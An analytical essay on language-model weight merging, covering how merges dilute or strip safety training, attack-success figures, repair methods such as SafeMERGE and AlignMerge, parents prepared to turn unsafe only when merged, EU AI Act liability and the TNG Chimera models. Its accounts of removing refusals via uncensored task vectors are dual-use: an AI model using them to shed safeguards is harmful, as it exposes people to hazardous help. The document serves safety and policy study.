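The example assumes that the steps can be separated, which isn't true of some tasks. In the financial question that Ueda and colleagues describe, the finance parent read the wrong number from the table. If the mathematics parent had been given that number, it would have calculated correctly from the wrong input. If hazardous tasks often need two kinds of knowledge at once, a merge could help even an expert who has both specialists. Interference could just as easily make the merge less useful. If the merge had only a 60 per cent chance of completing each step, its chance of finishing would fall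 to 13 per cent, no better than choosing between the specialists at random.

A good experiment would compare the merged model with each specialist alone, and with a person or program that can use both specialists. It would give each the same number of attempts and record which tasks each one completed. If the merged model did better than the specialists used together, merging would have added a new capability.

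Comparing the merged model with what a skilled user could do with both specialist parents does not quite fit the European Commission's test of significant change. In the example, the merged model is clearly more capable than either parent, regardless of what such a user could do. Whether it also poses more systemic risk depends on how many people could not have combined the specialists themselves.

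## What merging does to safeguards

A merge can make a model more dangerous by weakening its safeguards, even if it adds no new knowledge. Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests but mostly leaves its hazardous knowledge in place, so if a merge makes the model refuse less, users can access hazardous knowledge it already had.

Ma and colleagues showed how separate refusal is from general ability when they disabled part of the refusal behaviour of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model. The share of harmful requests it answered rose from 20 to 64 per cent, while its mathematics score fell only from 80 to 79 per cent and its general knowledge score from 74 to 73. Someone who looked only at ordinary benchmarks would have seen almost no change in the model.

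The European Commission's test for downstream modifiers covers systemic risk as well as capabilities, so a merge that only weakened refusals could in principle count as a significant change.

### How a merge loses its refusals

One way is dilution. Let b be the weights of a base model and s the change that safety training makes to them, so that the chat model's weights are b + s. Another developer fine-tunes the same base for coding, with no safety training, and gets b + t. The average of the two is

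½ × (b + s) + ½ × (b + t) = b + ½s + ½t

and only half of the safety change is left. With one safety-trained parent among five, a fifth would be left. The result is different if the coding specialist started from the chat model. Its weights are then b + s + t, and averaging it with the chat model gives b + s + ½t, which keeps the safety change in full unless the coding change happens to disturb it.

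Behaviour can shift abruptly as each model's share of the merge changes, which Klagges and colleagues found with one of R1's typical behaviours. Making half the change in the weights therefore does not necessarily halve the refusals.

Hu and colleagues measured dilution directly by merging base models with their instruction-tuned versions. The merged models' safety scores on ToxiGen, a test of toxic language, fell as the base model's share grew, then levelled off at roughly 43 to 60 per cent, near the base model's own score. The models' hazardous knowledge barely changed. ToxiGen does not test whether a model refuses to help with a weapon or a cyberattack, so the scores are only indirect evidence about the safeguards that matter most.

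A merged model can also inherit weakened safeguards from one parent. Some people publish "uncensored" models, altered to refuse less. The task vector of such a model includes a change that undoes safety training, and a merge adds this change along with any useful skills. Song and Zheng point out that the same arithmetic can add safety training to a model or remove it.

The unsafe parent may look ordinary. In *SafeMERGE*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on school mathematics problems. An automated judge flagged 5 per cent of the model's answers to harmful requests as unsafe before the fine-tuning and 27.8 per cent after it, although nothing in the training data was harmful. Someone looking for a mathematics model to merge would have no obvious reason to avoid this one.

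### One bad parent, or none?

Later papers usually trace the concern to *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch* (Hammoud and colleagues, 2024). Ma and colleagues credit it with showing that naively merging skill models into a safety-trained model makes it less safe. Hammoud and colleagues gave their merged models a fixed set of prompts and used an automated classifier to judge the answers. As a remedy, they generated synthetic safety data and used it to tune each merge.

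*AlignMerge* (Roy, Patel and colleagues, 2025) describes the finding in two ways that don't fit together well. It says that popular merging methods can produce a badly misaligned model even if each parent is safe, but also that a single misaligned parent can dominate the merged model's behaviour while hardly changing its scores on ordinary tasks. If all the parents were safe, merging itself did the damage, and checking the parents would not have helped. If one parent was unsafe, the merge passed on an existing fault that a check might have caught. The title of the 2024 paper clearly fits the second reading, so that paper is better evidence that merging passes on faults than that merging safe models creates them.

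### Merges that add a skill

Ma and colleagues have since run a larger and more controlled test. They merged each of three chat models with a mathematics model and, separately, with an uncensored model, using four merging methods at five strengths, producing 120 merged models. They gave every model 400 harmful requests and counted an answer as harmful only if two automated judges agreed that it was.

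Before merging, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 20 and 17 per cent of the requests. Adding the mathematics model lowered these rates, to as little as 9 and 7 per cent, but Ma and colleagues attribute most of the fall to the way the judges scored requests involving copyright. Adding the uncensored model pushed the rates up to 61 and 54 per cent. Mistral 7B had weaker safety training, and its rate rose from 48 per cent to between 51 and 65 per cent whichever model the researchers added. The choice of merging method changed the rates by at most 3.5 percentage points.

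They then tested some of the models against an automated attack, a program that searches for ways around a model's refusals. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers to a smaller set of 50 requests, for merges at a strength of 0.6.

| Model | Plain requests | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24 | 48 |
| with mathematics | 10 | 28 |
| with the uncensored model | 52 | 54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20 | 22 |
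| with mathematics | 6 | 12 |
| with the uncensored model | 30 | 34 |
| Mistral 7B | 50 | 50 |
| with mathematics | 64 | 54 |
| with the uncensored model | 58 | 68 |

The figures are rough because the test used only 50 requests. For example, the 28 per cent for Qwen with mathematics has a confidence interval from 17 to 42 per cent. But a second kind of attack gave the same ordering with a wider gap. The mathematics merges of Qwen gave harmful answers 66 to 76 per cent of the time and those of Llama 22 to 24 per cent, although the two had looked about equally safe on plain requests.

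Qwen was already easy to attack before the merge, and so was Gemma 2 9B, another model that Ma and colleagues tried. After a merge that added mathematics, Gemma gave harmful answers to 2 per cent of plain requests and 60 per cent of requests under attack, compared with 64 per cent under attack before the merge. A merged model can therefore carry over a fault from its base that a simple test doesn't detect.

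*A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) also reports that refusals held up in the ten models made by merging every pair from a pool of five task-specific models. Their rate of harmful answers to plain requests stayed close to zero. This fits the arithmetic above, since the safety training came from an aligned base and no parent had been made to refuse less. As with the plain requests in the table, the result is limited because a model can refuse all such requests and still comply when someone tries to get around its refusals.

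Some developers merge models to make them safer. In *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) trained separate models for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness and then combined them. Their merging method did 2 to 5 per cent better than training one model on mixed data, and 1 to 3 per cent better than earlier merging methods. These gains are modest, and the researchers still list the spread of toxic behaviour from parent models as an unsolved problem.

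Merging can also make safeguards interfere with each other. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Rocha and colleagues (2026) merged two versions of a Gemma 3 model with a billion weights, one trained to rate how harmful a request is and the other to refuse adversarial requests. Their subtitle describes the result as refusal overwriting recognition. One pair of small models is limited evidence, but it is a reason not to treat safety as a single property that a merge either preserves or removes.

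### Restoring layers with SafeMERGE

SafeMERGE repairs a fine-tuned model by restoring the parts that have drifted furthest from safe behaviour. Djuhera and colleagues designed it for a single model that has lost its refusals during fine-tuning, not for a merge of several specialists, although the repair is itself a merge. It works as follows:

1. Train a safe version of the original chat model on a small public set of harmful requests with safe answers. Djuhera and colleagues tried sets of 100 to 2,500 examples.
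2. In each layer, subtract the base model's weights from the chat model's. The difference shows how safety training changed that layer.
3. Measure how closely the fine-tuning change in the layer lines up with this difference, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for changes in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones.
4. If the similarity is below a threshold, take a weighted average of the layer and the same layer of the safe version. Otherwise leave it alone.

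Raising the threshold restores more layers, which makes the model safer but eventually reduces its new skill. The best thresholds were between 0.65 and 0.75, depending on the model.

The table shows results for four models fine-tuned on mathematics. It reports harmful answers as the percentage of answers that the judge flagged on one of the two sets of harmful requests.

| Model | Harmful answers: original | Fine-tuned | Repaired | Mathematics: fine-tuned | Repaired |
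|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 5.0 | 27.8 | 7.5 | 27.4 | 27.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.3 | 28.3 | 8.8 | 78.2 | 78.5 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 18.2 | 25.3 | 8.2 | 70.1 | 72.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 14.2 | 22.1 | 10.1 | 77.0 | 78.4 |

Three of the four ended up safer than the original chat model. Djuhera and colleagues repeated the experiment with models fine-tuned on medical questions and got similar results. Accuracy rose in six of the eight cases, and the largest loss was about 0.4 percentage points.

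The repair needs no training and can run without a graphics chip. Training the safe version takes a little compute. If the 2,500 examples averaged 500 tokens, training an 8-billion-weight model on them once would take about 6 × 10^16 FLOP. That is nearly a million times as much as merging three such models by task arithmetic, but only about one four-millionth of the one-third trigger for the 8-billion-weight model discussed earlier. The harder requirement for someone merging strangers' models is access to matching base and chat versions, which provide a safe reference for comparison.

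### Constraining the merge with AlignMerge

Roy and colleagues build the protection into the merge instead of repairing the model afterwards. AlignMerge starts from a safety-trained model and searches for the merged weights that make this sum as small as possible:

(distance from the specialists) + λ₁ × (movement in safety-sensitive directions) + λ₂ × (shortfall in alignment)²

Minimising the distance keeps the specialists' skills. The method finds the safety-sensitive directions by measuring which changes to the weights would most affect the model's answers to safety prompts. The merge can then move fairly freely in other directions.

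The shortfall depends on an alignment score, which measures how cleanly the model's internal signals separate safe from unsafe prompts. In Roy and colleagues' example, the original model scores 0.90 and the merged model should keep at least 95 per cent of that, or 0.855. A merge that scores 0.87 has no penalty. One that scores 0.84 falls short by 0.015, so its penalty is λ₂ × 0.015², or 0.000225λ₂. Because this is a penalty and not a strict limit, the merge can still end up below the minimum.

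The method was tested by merging a safety-tuned model with task specialists in five model families. The table compares it with three other methods. The last column is the change in general usefulness for Llama 3 8B, relative to one of the specialists.

| Method | Toxic answers, Llama 3 8B (%) | Toxic answers, average of four other families (%) | Change in usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 22.7 | 23.4 | −0.5 |
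| TIES | 17.6 | 18.5 | −1.1 |
| SafeMERGE | 11.8 | 12.4 | −1.6 |
| AlignMerge | 8.3 | 8.9 | −0.1 |

The safety-tuned Llama model gave toxic answers 6.1 per cent of the time and the two specialists about 25 per cent. Plain averaging produced a rate of 22.7 per cent, so adding a safe parent did little to offset the others. AlignMerge's rate was close to the safe parent's. Removing either of its two safety terms raised the rate to about 14 per cent, which suggests that both help keep it low.

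The loss of usefulness is slightly larger than the table shows, because Roy and colleagues measured it against the weaker of their two Llama specialists, which scored 0.6 below the stronger one. They also acknowledge that the method relies heavily on a single alignment score. A merge that met the required score but was unsafe in a way the score doesn't measure would pass.

A simpler approach is to add the safety change back to a specialist. *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors to Achieve Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* describes a method called MergeAlign, which mixes the task vector of a medical or financial specialist with that of a general chat model. For Llama 3 specialists, it brought substantial gains in safety with little or no loss in their own fields. (Roy and colleagues also report results for "MergeAlign", but they credit it to Hammoud and colleagues and describe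 a method that tunes the merge on synthetic safety data, so it is unclear which of the two they tested.)

These repairs can only restore safety that some reference model has. Ma and colleagues' own repair removes from a task vector the part that matches a known way of disabling refusals. On Qwen merged with the uncensored model, it cut harmful answers from 46 to 18 per cent without reducing mathematical performance. On Mistral it only brought the rate back to the original 48 per cent. It also failed on a parent that had lost its refusals through a different kind of further training, where the rate fell only from 47 to 45 per cent.

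### Why testing the parents is not enough

Testing a model before release shows how it behaves, but not how it will behave after a merge. That also depends on the other models in the merge, how much each contributes, and how robust the base model's safety training was. Merging in a mathematics model left Llama's refusals of harmful requests unchanged but made Mistral somewhat worse at refusing them. A clean safety test of a mathematics model would not have shown which result to expect.

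These are accidents, but tampering can also be deliberate. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) shows that someone can prepare parent models that pass safety checks individually but produce an unsafe model when merged. This is a stronger reason not to rely on parent tests than accidental damage is, because an attacker can choose parents for their ability to pass.

The parents' developers could not realistically test every merge in advance. Twelve public models with a common base can be combined in

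2^12 − 12 − 1 = 4,083

ways, counting every group of two or more, and each group can be merged by several methods and in any proportions. Most of these merges will never exist, and the developers of the parents won't usually hear about the ones that do.

Checking the parents is still worthwhile because it can catch an openly uncensored model before it goes into a merge. Ma and colleagues found that they could sometimes do this from the weights alone. They compared each task vector with a known change that disables refusals. The overlap was about 99 per cent for the uncensored models made in that way and about 0.1 per cent for the mathematics specialists. But one parent had lost its refusals through further training and gave harmful answers to 63 per cent of requests, and its overlap was also about 0.1 per cent. Testing that model with harmful requests would have exposed it, but would not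 have shown how safe a merge containing it would be.

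## Who counts as the developer of a merged model

Tests on the parent models cannot show how a merged model will behave, so someone has to test the merged model itself and take responsibility for any harm it does. That could be the developer of the base model, the people who fine-tuned the parent models, the person who merged them, the platform that hosts the result, or the company that uses it. These five differ in how much control they had over the merged model, what they knew about it, how well they could test it, and what they gained from it.

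### Five candidates

The base model's developer supplied most of what the merged model can do, and usually has the staff and chips to test thoroughly. In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, a study of modified models under EU law, Hacker and Holweg add the economic argument that a duty should fall on the "least-cost avoider", whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. If one developer fixes a fault at the source, everyone downstream is spared dealing with it.

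That works for faults already in the base model, but a fault that comes from the merge doesn't exist yet when the base developer runs its tests. The developer also doesn't control which models people combine, rarely hears about it, and usually earns nothing from the result.

A fine-tuner, such as a team that trained a chemistry model, knows what data it used and can test for the hazards of its own field. It is therefore reasonable to hold the fine-tuner responsible for publishing a parent model with hazardous knowledge or disabled refusals. But it has no more control over later merges than the base model's developer has, and often much less money for testing. If 12 teams each contributed a parent model, holding all of them responsible for the merged model would mostly discourage people from publishing harmless specialist models.

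The person who merges the models chooses the parent models, the method and the proportions. They are also the first person able to test the result, and they can decide not to publish it. Any reputation or product that comes from the merge is theirs. The main objection to counting them as the developer is that they may be a hobbyist who knows little about the parent models beyond their names.

Hobbyists can still afford a basic test. Giving 400 harmful requests to a model with 8 billion weights, with answers of 500 tokens, takes

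400 × 500 × 2 × (8 × 10^9) = 3.2 × 10^15 FLOP

or about ten seconds on an Nvidia A100 at its peak rate. The real job would take longer, and someone or something has to judge the answers, but it is well within a hobbyist's means. A serious test of whether the model could help with a biological weapon is not, because it needs experts.

A hosting platform such as Hugging Face can remove a model, and it has access to merges from all its users. Running the same 400 requests on 90,000 merged models of this size would take one A100 about 11 days at its peak rate, so the platform could run a simple screening test on every merge. The test would miss models that refuse plain requests but comply under attack. The platform also did not help choose the recipe, and a duty to examine every upload might lead it to refuse unusual but harmless models.

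Under the European Commission's guidelines, the provider of a model uploaded to somebody else's repository is the developer who uploaded it, not the platform, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu and the law firm Freshfields. Hacker and Holweg would give hosts separate duties modelled on the Digital Services Act, such as publishing transparency reports and letting users flag harm. They also cite a 2013 ruling in which Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that Google had to act on defamatory autocomplete suggestions once it knew about them. They expect courts to apply similar reasoning to people who modify generative models or make them publicly available. A host could then be liable for ignoring a warning about a dangerous merge, even though it had no duty to search for dangerous merges.

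The company that deploys the model knows its users and can test the model in the setting where they will use it. It can also add filters, and it earns the revenue. However, it may not know that the model is a merge. Making deployers responsible would also do nothing about someone who downloads the weights and misuses them at home.

Under the AI Act, a company that builds a product on someone else's model is normally the provider of an AI system, not of the model. Its duties are light unless it uses the system for a high-risk purpose such as recruitment or credit scoring. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) gives the example of a company that uses a general-purpose system to rank job applicants. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it changed the purpose, even if it made no technical changes. CERRE is a think tank, and the series that includes this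 paper had support or input from Apple and Microsoft, among others.

CERRE also considers a vendor that replaces the model inside an existing high-risk system with a newer version. Whether this counts as a substantial modification depends partly on whether the vendor's original assessment anticipated it. The same test would cover a vendor that replaced the model with a merged model, though the high-risk rules will not apply until late 2027 or 2028.

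The person who merges the models is the best candidate to hold responsible for faults that the merge creates, since nobody else both caused them and had an early chance to find them. The developers of the parent models should remain responsible for faults those models already had. This division is fair in principle, but it requires telling the two kinds of fault apart, and it does little good if the person who merged the models is anonymous.

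### New model or modification?

Someone who merges three models and publishes the result has placed something on the market. It is less clear whether they have also developed a model, which is the other part of the Act's definition of a provider. Definitions of a developer in US state laws raise a similar doubt.

Mondaq's legal briefing *European Commission issues guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models* points out that Recital 97, which allows modified models to count as new models, leaves the modifier's status open.

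Hacker and Holweg would treat a model as new if its architecture changes substantially or it behaves very differently from earlier models. They count distilled models as new, partly because the student can behave differently from its teacher and partly because training it is a large job. Their list of modifications does not include merging. A merged model can also behave differently from its parents, but merging involves no large training run, so the comparison with distillation doesn't settle whether a merged model is new.

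When a model is modified, Recital 109 limits the provider's obligations "to that modification or fine-tuning". For example, the provider might add information about the change, including new sources of training data, to the existing technical documentation. Hacker and Holweg think the recital might apply only to original providers who update their own models, or to anyone who modifies a model.

They prefer the second reading, for three reasons. The original provider often doesn't know that someone else has changed its model. The recital also refers to obligations along the value chain, which would be pointless if only one company were involved. Finally, under the first reading, nobody would be responsible for some dangerous changes. If an organisation fine-tuned a systemic-risk model on hate speech, neither that organisation nor the original provider would have to assess the resulting chatbot.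 All three reasons also apply to merging, and the first is stronger because a merge can have many original providers.

If the person who merges models does become a provider, their duties depend heavily on which recital applies. According to Hacker and Holweg, the provider of an entirely new model has all of a provider's duties from the beginning. Those duties would include documenting how the model was trained and on what data. Someone who merged three strangers' models usually cannot do this, because they don't know what data the strangers used, let alone what the base model's developer used.

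If the merge counts only as a modification, the person who made it has very little to document, because the duties cover only the change and a plain merge uses no new data. They could still record the exact version of each parent model, the merge method and the coefficients, which would be useful and take perhaps half an hour. They could also report how the merged model performs, but it is unclear whether test results for the whole model count as information about the modification.

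Even this short record may not be required, since most public merges would probably qualify for the open-model exemption. The recital is also written on the assumption that documentation already exists, but someone who merges several models may have several incompatible sets, or none.

Below the systemic-risk tier, a person who merges models must provide information they do not have if the merge counts as a new model, but almost nothing if it counts as a modification. Neither approach requires anyone to find out whether the merge made the model more dangerous. A more sensible duty would cover the recipe and the behaviour of the resulting model, which the person can know.

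### Putting a name on a model

A company can also become a provider through branding, however little compute it uses. Under Article 25(1)(a) of the Act, a company that puts its name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market takes on the provider's duties. Hacker and Holweg argue that the same rule should apply by analogy to general-purpose models, because a company that lends its reputation to a model encourages people to trust it.

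On one interpretation, an imaginary Prompt Company would count as the provider of a model if it gave its employees a system built on GPT-4 or an open model and called it PromptCompany-GPT. It would not count as the provider if it used a made-up name such as UnicornGPT.

This rule would cover some merges that the one-third criterion misses, because people who merge models often put their own name on the result. But it is a poor way to assign safety duties. Two firms could publish identical weights, one under its company name and the other under an invented one, and only the first would become a provider. A model's address on Hugging Face also includes the uploader's account name, so if that counted as branding, anyone who re-uploaded an unchanged copy could become its provider. And applying the rule to models is only an analogy, since lawmakers wrote Article 25 for high-risk systems and did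 not extend it to models.

### Compensation for harm

Provider status may also affect who pays when a model causes harm. The EU revised its Product Liability Directive in late 2024 to cover software, including AI models, and member states have until December 2026 to put the changes into national law. Under Article 8(2), anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then makes it available counts as a manufacturer. Hacker and Holweg argue that the directive should match the AI Act one-to-one, so that a new provider is also a new manufacturer and "substantial modification" means the same thing in both laws.

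If the one-third rule determines who is a new provider, a person who merges models will never be one, and strictly matching manufacturer status to provider status would mean that they are never a manufacturer either. But Hacker and Holweg also say that a modifier could be liable as a manufacturer, or under national tort law, regardless of their status under the AI Act. They were working from the Commission's April 2025 draft. They would judge a modification by its consequences as well as by compute.

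The directive covers death, injury, damage to consumers' property and loss of their data, but not harms such as discrimination or defamation, which fall under national law. Article 2(2) exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. This exemption probably covers most hobbyists' merges.

Hacker and Holweg would divide liability between the original developer and a modifier by comparing the original model with the modified one. If the original does not produce the harmful output at a statistically significant rate, the modification must be the cause and the modifier is liable. If the original does produce it, the original developer is liable. They share liability if both contributed.

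For a merged model, this comparison requires testing every parent. In the AlignMerge experiments, a plain average of a safe parent and two specialists that were more toxic than it was nearly as toxic as the specialists. The comparison would trace the toxicity to the specialists' developers, although the person who merged the models chose to include the specialists and could have measured the merged model's toxicity.

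The comparison would fail completely if an attacker had prepared the parent models to become unsafe only when merged. Each parent would appear safe on its own, and the person who merged them in good faith would appear to be the only cause of the unsafe behavior.

### The Chimera models

In 2025 the German firm TNG Technology Consulting merged some of the largest open-weight models then available and published the results. The first, DeepSeek-R1T-Chimera, came out in late April. It combined DeepSeek's V3-0324 and R1, both derived from DeepSeek-V3.

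These models use only 37 billion of their 671 billion weights for each token. Most of the rest belong to "routed experts", small sub-networks inside the layers. A router in each of these layers picks eight of 256 routed experts for each token, and a separate shared expert processes every token. Klagges and colleagues, who built the Chimera at TNG, suspected that R1's reasoning ability was mainly in its routed experts.

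The published model combines all the routed experts from R1 with everything else, including the routers, from V3-0324, instead of averaging the two parents. The files contain 91,991 blocks of weights, which the merging program could process one at a time. The model was not fine-tuned afterwards.

The second model, R1T2, followed at the start of July with a third parent, R1-0528, which is DeepSeek's update of R1. TNG Technology Consulting describes R1T2 as about 20 per cent faster than R1 and more than twice as fast as R1-0528 in *Release of DeepSeek-TNG R1T2 Chimera* (2025). R1T2's Hugging Face page lists the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the model.

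The scores in the table come from a copy of the R1T2 model card that another account posted on Hugging Face. TNG measured its own two models and mostly used published scores for the parent models. Higher is better except in the last row.

| Test | V3-0324 | R1 | R1-0528 | R1T | R1T2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics, 2024 | 59.4 | 79.8 | 91.4 | 74.7 | 82.3 |
| Competition mathematics, 2025 | 49.6 | 70.0 | 87.5 | 58.3 | 70.0 |
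| Graduate-level science | 68.4 | 71.5 | 81.0 | 72.0 | 77.9 |
| Programming | 44.9 | 52.0 | 71.6 | 48.4 | 64.4 |
| Hallucination rate | 8.0 | 14.3 | 7.7 | not given | 5.5 |

R1T2 did at least as well as R1 on all these tests, but R1-0528 was better at mathematics, science and programming. Hallucination rate is the only measure in the table on which R1T2 did better than every parent. TNG also acknowledges on the card that its new choice of tests showed a larger gap between R1 and the first Chimera, R1T, than it had published earlier, so the claim that R1T roughly matched R1 depended a good deal on which tests were used.

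By late May 2025, Chutes, a company that runs models for others, was processing close to 5 billion tokens a day with the first Chimera.

### The one-third rule applied to the Chimeras

For a model of this design, the estimate of training compute uses the 37 billion weights that are active for each token. With about 15 trillion training tokens, roughly the figure that DeepSeek has given for V3, it comes to

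6 × (37 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The one-third trigger is therefore about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. R1T consists of copied blocks, so building it took almost no floating-point operations. Even averaging all the weights of two models this size takes only three operations per weight, or 2 × 10^12 FLOP. The trigger is more than 500 billion times higher.

TNG also used compute to test different merges. If that compute counted, TNG would have had to run about 15 trillion tokens through the merges to reach the trigger. At the rate Chutes was processing tokens with R1T in May 2025, this would take about eight years.

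TNG is therefore not the provider of either model under the numerical criterion. The more general test is whether the merge changed a model significantly. *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, a European Commission summary page, refers to "significant modifications" without mentioning compute. R1T2 scored 23 points higher than V3-0324 on the 2024 mathematics test, which looks significant. But it scored only slightly higher than R1, and the stronger R1-0528 was already public. The answer again depends on which parent counts as the original.

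Hacker and Holweg's branding rule gives a different result again. The second model's full name is DeepSeek-TNG R1T2 Chimera, so TNG would probably be its provider. The first model's name does not include TNG, so if the account name doesn't count, TNG would not be its provider. The two models' risks do not justify treating them differently.

Treating TNG as the provider would change little in practice. The base model's estimated compute is well below 10^25 FLOP, so the merged models would belong in the lower tier unless the Commission designated them as systemic-risk models. With an open licence and no training data, TNG would have almost nothing to document. Both models came out before 2 August 2025, so their provider would have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

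In the R1T2 card's section on the AI Act, TNG recommends that each user in the EU either study the new requirements and assess their own compliance, or stop using the model in the EU after 1 August 2025. This is advice, not a legal finding, and TNG does not say whether it considers itself the provider.

The advice seems to go further than the Act. The duties that began on 2 August 2025 fall on providers of general-purpose models, not on people who only run them. R1T2 came out about two weeks before the Commission published its final guidelines, so TNG may have written the passage before knowing where the Commission would set the limit for modifiers. The passage still leaves users to work out compliance, although they know less about the merge than TNG does.

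Users also get little information about safety. Klagges and colleagues report tests of mathematics, conversation and coding, but none of safety. On risk and proper use, the first model's card, TNG Technology Consulting's *DeepSeek R1T Chimera*, and the R1T2 card both refer readers to guidelines that Microsoft wrote for a different model based on R1.

Those guidelines may not fit either merge well. According to the R1T2 card, an outside project called SpeechMap.ai found R1T2 "significantly more reserved" than R1T, though less so than R1-0528. This presumably means that R1T2 declines more requests than R1T. If so, two merges by the same team that share two parents differ noticeably in what they will answer.

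### Tracing a merged model's parents

The Chimeras are unusually easy to trace because TNG named all the parents. But the R1T2 card does not specify which weights came from which parent, so an outsider could not rebuild the model from it. Many other models have no such list of parents, as the gaps in Laufer and colleagues' data showed.

Ancestry becomes harder to follow when people merge models that are already merges. Suppose one person averages models A and B, another averages A and C, and a third averages the two results:

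½ × (½A + ½B) + ½ × (½A + ½C) = ½A + ¼B + ¼C

Someone who averaged B with C, and then averaged the result with A, would get exactly the same weights. Nobody can therefore tell from the weights who made which merge, or in what order. The number of contributors also grows quickly. If every merge has three parents, a model four generations on can have 3^4 = 81 original contributors, each with little more than 1 per cent of the total.

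The shares of A, B and C are easier to recover, in principle. A plain merge is a weighted sum of task vectors, so a model with billions of weights provides billions of equations for a few unknown shares. An investigator who had the right candidate parents could solve for the shares on an ordinary computer. The calculation fails if one of the parents is private, and it becomes less exact if the merging method dropped some of the changes or if someone fine-tuned the merged model afterwards.

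Developers can also fingerprint their models, for example by training in a fixed reply to an unusual secret prompt so that they can recognise copies later. Averaging affects this fingerprint in the same way as it affects safety training. If the base model already had the fingerprint, every parent has it and the merged model keeps it in full, unless other changes disturb it. But it then identifies only the family, because every descendant of the base has the same mark. If one fine-tuner added the fingerprint later, averaging two parents leaves half of that change, and averaging 12 leaves a twelfth.

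Merging in half of a change may not produce half of the behaviour. R1's marker for the end of its reasoning appeared abruptly when R1's share of the merge reached about a half. Like a fine-tuner's fingerprint, that marker is a fixed response that a developer trained into one parent, so a fingerprint could also vanish once that parent's share became too small.

Hacker and Holweg propose two voluntary registries. In one, developers would deposit original versions of their models, so that investigators could check whether a fault was there from the start. The other would record the main features of modified models. For a merged model, that record would have to list every parent model and its share. The registries would help people who want to show where their model came from, but someone who deliberately merged an uncensored model would have no reason to register it.

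### Weights that resist merging

A developer could instead try to release a model that works normally on its own but fails when someone merges it. The earlier methods rearrange a network's internal units without changing its output, so the units no longer line up with those of a sibling model. Two of these methods, PaRaMS and Merge-Lock, apply more elaborate versions of this idea to a language model's attention layers.

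Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Making Models Unmergeable via Scaling-Sensitive Loss Landscape* that these methods need the complete weights, whereas many developers publish only an adapter. In their tests on adapters, Merge-Lock ruined the model even before merging, and PaRaMS hardly affected merging.

Their own method, TRAP², builds the resistance in during fine-tuning. It relies on the fact that merging usually changes the strength of each task vector. An average of four models, for instance, contains each task vector at a quarter of its original strength. At every training step, the method:

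1. measures the model's loss with the task vector at full strength;
2. picks another strength at random, scales the task vector to it and measures the loss again;
3. adjusts the weights to lower the first loss and raise the second.

The quantity to minimise is

(loss at full strength) − k × (weighted loss at the other strength)

where k sets the balance between usefulness and protection. The result is a model that performs well only at exactly the strength at which its developer released it.

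Jang and colleagues tested this mainly on an image-recognition model with eight adapters, each trained for a different task. In each merge, they protected only one of the eight. The table shows average accuracy in per cent. The base model scored 42.5 without any adapter.

| What they tested | No protection | One adapter protected |
|---|---|---|
| Adapters used separately | 88.1 | 88.1 |
| Merge by task arithmetic | 48.3 | 23.1 |
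| Merge by TIES | 48.0 | 36.5 |
| Merge that uses sample data to set the shares | 64.8 | 32.3 |
| Merge, then fine-tuning on task data | 56.9 | 45.5 |
| Merge with shares learned by distillation | 73.8 | 49.2 |

(The first row compares adapters trained with and without the method.)

The protection did not harm the adapters when they were used alone, but it made every merge in the table worse. Merges by task arithmetic and TIES did worse than the untouched base model, even though the researchers let the person merging search for the best coefficient. An opponent with training data for the tasks could recover part of the lost performance. The method also worked when the researchers fine-tuned all the weights instead of an adapter. In a smaller experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, two mathematics adapters kept their accuracy when used alone, but accuracy collapsed in merges that included a protected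 one.

These are good results for image recognition, but the evidence on language models is thin, and Jang and colleagues include wider testing in their future work. Each training step took 1.72 times as long as usual, though training often needed fewer steps. The developer also has to choose k separately for each dataset, and the method can't distinguish people who have permission to merge the model from those who don't.

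The method's basic assumption may not hold for every kind of merge. TNG built the first Chimera by copying whole blocks at full strength rather than scaling them down. A protected model might still fail when someone replaces part of it, but Jang and colleagues do not report testing this. Their method trains against a change in overall strength. The protection also leaves the model's answers intact, so an opponent could train an unprotected model on them and merge that instead. This would take far more compute than a merge, but still very little compared with the one-third trigger.

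A base model's developer could protect its own fine-tuned chat version this way, but not the base, because the method protects a change made to a shared base. Anyone could still fine-tune the base and merge the results. Someone could also use the technique for sabotage, since a protected adapter damages the other skills in a merge as well as its own. Jang and colleagues recommend labelling protected models as intended for use on their own, but an uploader who wanted to spoil other people's merges would leave the label off.

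## Tests based on capability or risk instead of compute

A regulator could test how much a modified model's behaviour has changed, or ask whether that type of change is likely to make the model more dangerous, instead of counting the operations used to modify it. Researchers and lawyers have proposed both sorts of rule. Their proposals mostly concern fine-tuning and none mentions weight merging, so applying them to a merge takes some interpretation.

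### Measuring a change in behaviour

*A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to decide when a modified model should count as a new one under the AI Act. It would run the same tests on the original and the modified model and measure how much the results differ. The study, written for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, is one of six by outside experts, and the Centre says this work informed the Commission's guidelines of July 2025. The Commission nevertheless chose compute as its criterion, and the study does not represent its position.

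Their preferred measure uses capability profiles, which are lists of scores on a few broad dimensions of ability. The dimensions come from a companion study by Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*. They began with 14 abilities drawn from research on human and artificial intelligence, then cut the list to four domains to save developers work:

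- attention and search;
- comprehension and compositional expression;
- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction;
- quantitative and logical reasoning.

Testers rate how much of an ability each question requires, and a model's score reflects the level of difficulty it can handle. The score therefore depends less on the choice of benchmarks than a plain average would. Profiles of these scores have also predicted how models perform on unfamiliar tasks.

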